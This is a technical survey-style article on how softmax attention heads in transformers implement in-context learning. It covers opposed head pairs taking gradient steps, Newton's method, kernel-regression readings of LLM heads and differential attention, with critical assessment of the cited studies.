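With three heads, the arrangement varied between runs. In the model that He and colleagues describe, all three heads contributed to both labels. One head was negative for both, one was positive for both, and the third was negative for the first label and positive for the second. They call this superposition, which means that a network stores more functions than it has separate components for.

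Three heads can replace four, as the example below shows. Its weights have the same pattern of signs as the learned weights, but different values. Dividing all the key-query weights by a large number and multiplying all the output weights by the same number gives a close approximation.

| Head | ω, inputs 1–2 | ω, inputs 3–4 | ω, inputs 5–6 | μ, first label | μ, second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
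| 1 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 | 1 |

The output weights for each label sum to zero, so the mean label cancels. The step size along an input is the sum of μω over the heads. For the first label, the step size is 0 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 1/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 1 for inputs 3 and 4, and 1/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 0 for inputs 5 and 6. For the second label, the step sizes for the same three pairs are 0, 1 and 1. Each label therefore has its own gradient step, which uses only the inputs that label depends on. He and colleagues verified that the learned weights approximately satisfy these conditions.

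The example also shows that N labels need N + 1 heads rather than 2N. Each label has a list of output weights, one for each head. Each list must sum to zero, and no list may be a linear combination of the others, or the steps could not be set independently. With two heads, any list that sums to zero is a multiple of (1, −1), so the labels in a two-head model have to share one pair.

In the three-head model, as with narrow heads, the curvature terms no longer cancel, so the error shrinks in proportion to the size of ω instead of its square. He and colleagues say that the three-head model learns the same estimator as the four-head model, but this is true only to first order.

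In every trained model, each label's prediction used past values of that label but not of the other. The two labels share their coefficients on inputs 3 and 4, so the values of one help to estimate coefficients for the other. Using both labels would probably require additional heads that look only at the shared inputs.

### Other tasks and architectures

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, trained two softmax heads on a related task. Their layer received the labelled examples and a current estimate of the coefficients, and learned to output the estimate after one more gradient step. At test time they applied the layer repeatedly to its own output. They used 32 dimensions and 24 examples, trained on sequences of only two gradient steps, and repeated each setting eight times.

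An opposed pair of heads can approximate this update. If the values are the inputs x_i and the scores are ±γ times the current error on each label, the difference between the heads' outputs points along the debiased gradient. With enough training tasks, the two-head softmax model and a single linear head both stayed stable for many more steps than they were trained on. Two opposed heads would produce this stability, but stability alone doesn't prove that the heads were opposed.

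The two kinds of attention differed when training data were scarce. At intermediate amounts of data, the error of both models grew quickly over successive steps. The failures of linear attention divided fairly sharply into slow and fast growth, while the change was more gradual for softmax attention. Takanami and Pehlevan point out that a linear layer responds to a small error in the same way at every step, whereas a softmax layer's response depends on the current estimate. A softmax layer's output is also a combination of averages over the examples, so each step can change the estimate only by a bounded amount, and the error cannot keep growing exponentially.

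Extra heads again seem to matter little on curved targets once a model has enough of them. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* reports experiments with fourth-degree polynomials and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The models had several layers, and some included feed-forward layers, which process each column separately. Their error fell similarly with prompt length whether they had four heads or one head for every eight examples. Softmax models reached about the same error as models that combined ReLU attention with a final linear layer. Models with linear attention throughout started at a similar error but improved more slowly with more data. The comparison starts at several heads, so it doesn't test the step from one head to two.

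Spare heads also appear on other tasks. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study a model in which the relevant information sits at a single position in the input. After an initial phase without specialisation, different heads align one after another with the hidden directions in the data. The paper aims to explain why, in practice, many heads stay redundant and learn similar representations. In the four-head model of He and colleagues, that description fits the two negative heads that share a role better than it fits the idle head.

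Layer normalisation could change the results more. Standard transformers use it to rescale each column to a common length. He and colleagues left it out because vanishing and exploding gradients are not a problem in a single layer. If applied before the attention layer, it would remove the query's length. The right answer β·x_q is proportional to that length, so in five dimensions even a model with the exact β would have an excess error of about 0.09. An opposed pair might still form, but it could no longer match a gradient step.

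The clearest disagreement comes from reinforcement learning. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) trains attention layers to imitate SARSA, a method that updates estimates of future reward after each action. After 100 updates on each of 100 new decision problems, models trained on 100 tasks earned these average returns, where higher is better:

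| Attention | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.290 | – |
| ReLU | 0.112 | 0.055 |
| Softmax | 0.076 | 0.104 |

With 5,000 training tasks, the linear model matched SARSA, while the softmax models stopped improving early, with either one head or two. The paper's explanation is that a softmax head cannot represent the update exactly, so the model needs more heads to approximate it. In the construction where two softmax heads copy one linear head, the copy is off by a correction term. This term is small in the regression prompts because inputs and labels average close to zero. Rewards and state descriptions need not average close to zero, so two heads may not be enough for them.

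However, what the models can represent can't fully explain the results. Two ReLU heads can reproduce a linear head exactly, yet they had the lowest return of all five models when trained on 100 tasks.

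## Evidence from deeper transformers and pretrained language models

Almost all the evidence for opposed heads comes from models with a single attention layer, trained only on regression prompts. Pretrained language models have many layers and learn from ordinary text. Researchers can test whether these models' outputs resemble those of kernel regression or gradient descent, or whether particular heads carry out such a computation. As in the one-layer experiments, similar outputs can't establish what the heads compute.

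### Head use in deeper regression models

Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024), in *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, trained softmax transformers with three to six layers and one to eight heads per layer on sparse linear regression. Only four of the 16 input coordinates, chosen at random, affected the labels. Each training prompt had 12 labelled examples and four queries. In most settings, models with four or eight heads had lower excess error than one-head models with the same number of parameters.

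To measure how much each head mattered, the researchers set its output to zero and recorded the rise in error as a share of the total rise for its layer. The heads in the first layer mattered about equally, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the others.

They then kept every first-layer head but only the most important head in each later layer, and trained the pruned model for another 60,000 steps. It performed almost as well as the original at every layer. One head per later layer is therefore enough, though the remaining heads may have learned to do what the removed heads did during the extra training.

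Chen, Zhao and Zou propose that the model first rescales the inputs and then fits them:

1. For each coordinate j, the first layer computes its correlation with the labels, r_j = (1/L) Σ x_ij y_i.
2. It multiplies coordinate j of every input by r_j.
3. Each later layer takes one gradient descent step on the rescaled inputs.

The numbers r_j are the coefficients after one gradient step of size 1 from zero. A one-layer model would use them for its final answer, whereas this algorithm uses them to pick out the relevant coordinates. After the next step, of size η, the coefficient on original coordinate j is ηr_j³. The coefficient for a coordinate with r_j = 0.1 is then a thousandth of that for a coordinate with r_j = 1.

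With k relevant coordinates, the excess error is provably at most of order σ²(k/L + dk²/L²), up to logarithmic factors. For least squares, ridge regression and ordinary gradient descent, the excess error is at least of order σ²d/L once L is larger than d. The first bound requires L to be at least of order k³d^(2/3), even for a single gradient step. That is about 400 here, far more than the 12 examples used in training.

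The construction also needs 16 linear-attention heads, one per coordinate, while the trained models had at most eight softmax heads. The direct evidence for rescaling is that gradient descent on the first layer's outputs reached a lower error when the outputs came from four-head and eight-head models than when they came from one-head models. Features from several heads are therefore more useful than those from one head, but they need not be the proposed correlations.

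The results suggest that the later layers don't rely on opposed pairs. Removing either head of an opposed pair leaves a large multiple of the mean label in the prediction, so both heads should look important. A single softmax head can take a gradient step if the values it averages have mean zero, which an earlier layer could ensure by subtracting their mean. Chen, Zhao and Zou did not test whether an earlier layer does this.

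### Gradient steps or Newton steps

In 2023, researchers disagreed about what the layers of deep regression models compute. Von Oswald and colleagues found that deep attention-only models learn GD++, an accelerated form of gradient descent. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the layers closely match Iterative Newton's method, with each middle layer advancing by about three iterations. They also found that transformers work well on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, where gradient descent works poorly.

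Newton's method inverts the matrix S = XᵀX/L by repeating the update M ← 2M − MSM. If it starts from M = ηI, its prediction after k iterations equals the prediction after 2^k gradient descent steps of size η. On the four points from the earlier sections, S is 1.5 and the correct slope is 2. With η = 0.5, one, two and four gradient descent steps give slopes of 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992. Newton's method gives the same slopes after zero, one and two iterations.

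Researchers can therefore distinguish Newton's method from gradient descent by the rate of progress between layers, but not by a single layer's predictions. Three Newton iterations multiply the number of equivalent gradient steps by eight, whereas a layer of plain gradient descent adds one step.

Later work has shown more about what transformers can represent than about what they learn. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that linear attention combined with ReLU layers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression. Chen, Zhao and Zou took their account of the later layers from earlier work, so their head counts aren't evidence for one of the two methods over the other. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) still describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

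### What drives a language model's predictions

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested both outputs and internal activations. The language model had to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and each state emits visible symbols with its own probabilities. This task differs from regression on labelled pairs, but the candidate algorithms included gradient descent and a kernel method.

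In tests of 12 open-weight language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 kinds of sequence, predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the context grew. No candidate method matched the models in every setting. The closest were n-gram methods, which fit a predictor to the last few symbols, and spectral methods, which use counts of single symbols, pairs and triples.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a linear readout could recover each candidate's estimates from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. Next, they ran the model on one sequence, replaced some activations with values taken or computed from another sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed to match.

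The two tests often gave different results. On sequences with slowly changing states and noisy symbols, the readout could recover an estimate based on the last symbol alone, but replacing that estimate had almost no effect on the output. Replacing an estimate based on the last four symbols had a much stronger effect. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, the readout worked well, but replacing even the whole activation vector did not steer the prediction.

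Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their evidence is stronger for the finite window than for gradient descent. Their linear n-gram class includes both ridge regression and gradient descent, and their interventions compared whole classes of algorithm, so the results don't distinguish between ways of fitting the same predictor. They also studied layers rather than heads, so the results can't show whether any two heads work as a pair.

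### Attention weights as kernel weights

Induction heads are a clearer case of kernel-like averaging. These are circuits of two attention layers that find an earlier match to the current text and copy the token that followed it. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the scale of the attention weights determines how strict the match must be, much as ω sets the width of a head's window. At a large scale, the circuit counts only exact matches of a fixed length, while at a smaller scale it also gives weight to shorter matches and to tokens that don't match at all.

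For example, if each matching token added ω to the score, a three-token match would get e^ω times the weight of a two-token match. A token at the start of the sequence can also receive a constant share of attention, which has the same effect as adding a few imaginary observations to the counts.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tested whether single heads average labels in this way on text classification tasks. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. For each head, they took the highest attention weight on each example, used these weights to average the example labels, and chose the label with the largest total. They compared this choice with the model's own answer and with the correct one.

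The table gives their results as percentages. "Best head" means the best one for each task, and "same head" means one head used for all tasks.

| Task | Agreement with GPT-J, best head | Agreement with GPT-J, same head | GPT-J accuracy | Best-head accuracy | Same-head accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 86.4 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 83.6 | 71.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
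| MNLI (logical relations between sentences) | 62.8 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 97.4 | 80.8 |
| Hateful tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| Ironic tweets | 73.2 | 64.2 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 44.6 |
| Offensive tweets | 76.8 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 46.2 |

The film-review results are the most convincing. On the tweet tasks, GPT-J does little better than guessing, so agreement there may reflect a shared preference for one label. The comparison lacks a simple majority vote over the example labels, which would show how much the attention weights add to the agreement.

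The MNLI figures can't all describe the same test examples. If a head is right on 80.8% of examples and GPT-J on 38.3%, they can agree on at most 57.5%, but the reported agreement is 62.2%. The SST-2 figures also vary within the paper, whose text gives GPT-J 89.6% accuracy and the best head 89.2% agreement.

Agreement also doesn't show that the head produces the answer. The best SST-2 head is in layer 17, and earlier layers may already have classified a review as positive, in which case the head could attend to positive examples because of that answer. Han and colleagues did not test this by changing a head's attention and checking whether the output changed accordingly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a related warning about the word "kernel", because classical kernels compare fixed inputs, whereas attention compares hidden states that already combine information from the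 preceding text.

Their theory doesn't clearly favour kernel averaging over gradient descent either. It shows that ideal Bayesian prediction approaches kernel regression as the number of examples grows, apart from an error that depends on how far the task differs from the pretraining data. The kernel is φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x'), where φ(x) is a vector of features of text x and Λ is the covariance of those features. Unlike softmax weights, this kernel can be negative. The proof also divides by the number of examples instead of the sum of the kernel values, which gives

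ŷ = (1/L) Σ y_i φ(x_i)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x_q)

This is one preconditioned gradient step on the features, so the theorem supports this kind of predictor, which an opposed pair of heads approximates, at least as well as it supports a single softmax head.

Later work builds the kernel into the model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of Han and colleagues, where the kernel structure is only implicit in a model trained for another purpose.

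### Fitting a kernel to the outputs

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, studied a task with no labels. They gave LLaMA-2 up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from a distribution and read off its probabilities for the next number. They compared these with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each observed number and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/(Lh)) Σ K((x − x_i)/h)

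Here h is the bandwidth. This is closely related to the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, whose denominator is also a sum of kernel values over the examples.

A standard Gaussian kernel did not match LLaMA-2's estimates, so Liu and colleagues used a kernel proportional to exp(−|bx|^s), where s controls the shape and b keeps the variance fixed. This kernel is Gaussian when s = 2 and has a sharp peak and heavy tails when s is below 1. They fitted s and the bandwidth h to bring the kernel estimate as close as possible to LLaMA-2's.

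For a narrow Gaussian target, the fit to the 13-billion-parameter model's estimates was close. The shape parameter s rose from about 0.1 to about 1 as the context grew, though it became uncertain after about 20 numbers. The bandwidth shrank much faster than the standard rate of L^(−1/5). With few numbers, LLaMA-2 therefore behaved as if each observation made that exact value much more likely but left some probability almost everywhere else.

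Liu and colleagues describe this as a two-parameter model, but they refitted both parameters at every context length, which allows up to 400 fitted values for a prompt of 200 numbers. The close fit is still informative because the same procedure could not reproduce a Bayesian histogram, though it is evidence only about outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a "dispersive induction head", which raises the probability of similar tokens as well as exact matches, might be responsible, but they did not identify one.

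### Testing gradient descent on LLaMA

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the gradient-descent account on LLaMA-7B with four text classification data sets. They put one to eight labelled examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent. In each fine-tuning run, they updated either all the weights or only the value matrix of one layer, where earlier work had suggested an implicit model might be located.

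In-context learning and fine-tuning differed clearly in accuracy and in which ten tokens were most probable. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the top tokens less than switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%, and it took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, comparable to in-context learning with a few examples.

This is good evidence that LLaMA's in-context learning is not equivalent to fine-tuning its own weights. It is less informative about the kind of gradient step an opposed pair takes, which involves a small set of coefficients held only in the activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every possible sub-model.

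They also tried ten orderings of the same eight examples. LLaMA's in-context predictions varied more with the order than its predictions after fine-tuning did, including fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent and Adam. Full-batch gradient descent, kernel regression and an opposed pair without position signals all give the same result in any order, so order sensitivity counts against each as a complete explanation. Han and colleagues list it as something their account cannot explain.

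Causal masking, which prevents each token from using later ones, could account for part of the effect. *Beyond the Black Box* describes constructions in which this masking leads to online gradient descent, which processes examples one at a time with a step size that never shrinks. The result then depends on the order of the examples and may not converge to the best solution.

Shen and colleagues also criticised the weights that von Oswald and colleagues set by hand. They objected, in part, that a model has no obvious way to learn the factor 1/L, but softmax attention doesn't need that factor.

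Another objection was that the computation would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices are much denser. But in an attention-only model, rotating the coordinates of the hidden vectors can make these sparse matrices dense without changing any prediction, so density alone doesn't rule out the computation.

### Architectures that subtract attention maps

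Some language models subtract attention maps by design. In *Differential Transformer* (2024), each head computes two sets of softmax weights and applies their difference to shared values:

(softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ/√D) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ/√D)) V

The stated purpose of the subtraction is to cancel noise, as a differential amplifier does with two electrical signals. Both maps may spread some attention over irrelevant text, and subtracting one from the other removes what they share.

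The algebra is close to that of opposed regression heads. Suppose the two maps use key-query weights ω₁ and ω₂ on the same scores s_i. For small weights, the combined weight on example i is approximately

(1 − λ)/L + (ω₁ − λω₂)(s_i − s̄)/L

If λ = 1, the first term and the mean label disappear. If ω₂ = −ω₁ as well, the result is an opposed pair up to a scaling factor. If ω₂ = 0 instead, the second map subtracts the plain mean, which corresponds to replacing the negative head with a zero head.

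Any λ other than 1 leaves some of the mean label in the prediction. On the four points, with a query of 1, lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 raises the prediction of the pair at ω = ±0.1 from 2.493 to 3.24.

This link comes from the algebra. The papers discussed here justify subtraction as a way to cancel noise and don't present it as a way to take gradient steps. Standard attention can also learn to subtract, as the two-head regression models did.

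Later designs combine the maps in different ways. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) gives more heads to the signal maps and lets them share a smaller group of noise maps. Opposed regression heads can also split into groups of unequal size. *NDT* (2026) proposes a Non-Differential Transformer. It argues that the benefit comes from maps specialising in different concepts and that a model should add them. Adding two softmax maps with positive coefficients and shared values can't produce negative weights, so on its own it can't cancel the mean label.

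*NDT* reports that the Differential Transformer has done well empirically in language modelling and long-context understanding. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025) notes that the model has as many parameters as a standard transformer but needs much more computation and peak memory. Better language modelling wouldn't show that the two maps have opposite key-query weights, because the noise-cancelling account also works with two positive maps.

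### Opposed pairs inside language models

None of these studies reports an opposed pair of heads doing regression inside a pretrained language model. They didn't look for one, so this is only weak evidence that such pairs are absent.

A direct test would need to change individual heads and measure the effect. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the causal effects of individual attention heads on in-context inference in models as large as Llama-3.1 70B. The task was not regression, but the same method could test a suspected pair of heads.

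In the one-layer, two-head model of He and colleagues, adding 1 to every label has almost no effect on the prediction while both heads are in place. It would raise the prediction by about 3.5 with the negative head removed, and lower it by about 3.5 with the positive head removed. These results suggest looking in deeper transformers for two heads that cause similarly large, opposite shifts when removed separately but hardly any shift when removed together.

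An opposed pair cancels the mean label, so a language model would also need a way to restore it. Another head could add it, or the pair's output weights could sum to 1 instead of 0, as in the earlier construction for affine functions. A search that accepted only pairs whose output weights sum to 0 could therefore miss a working regression circuit.
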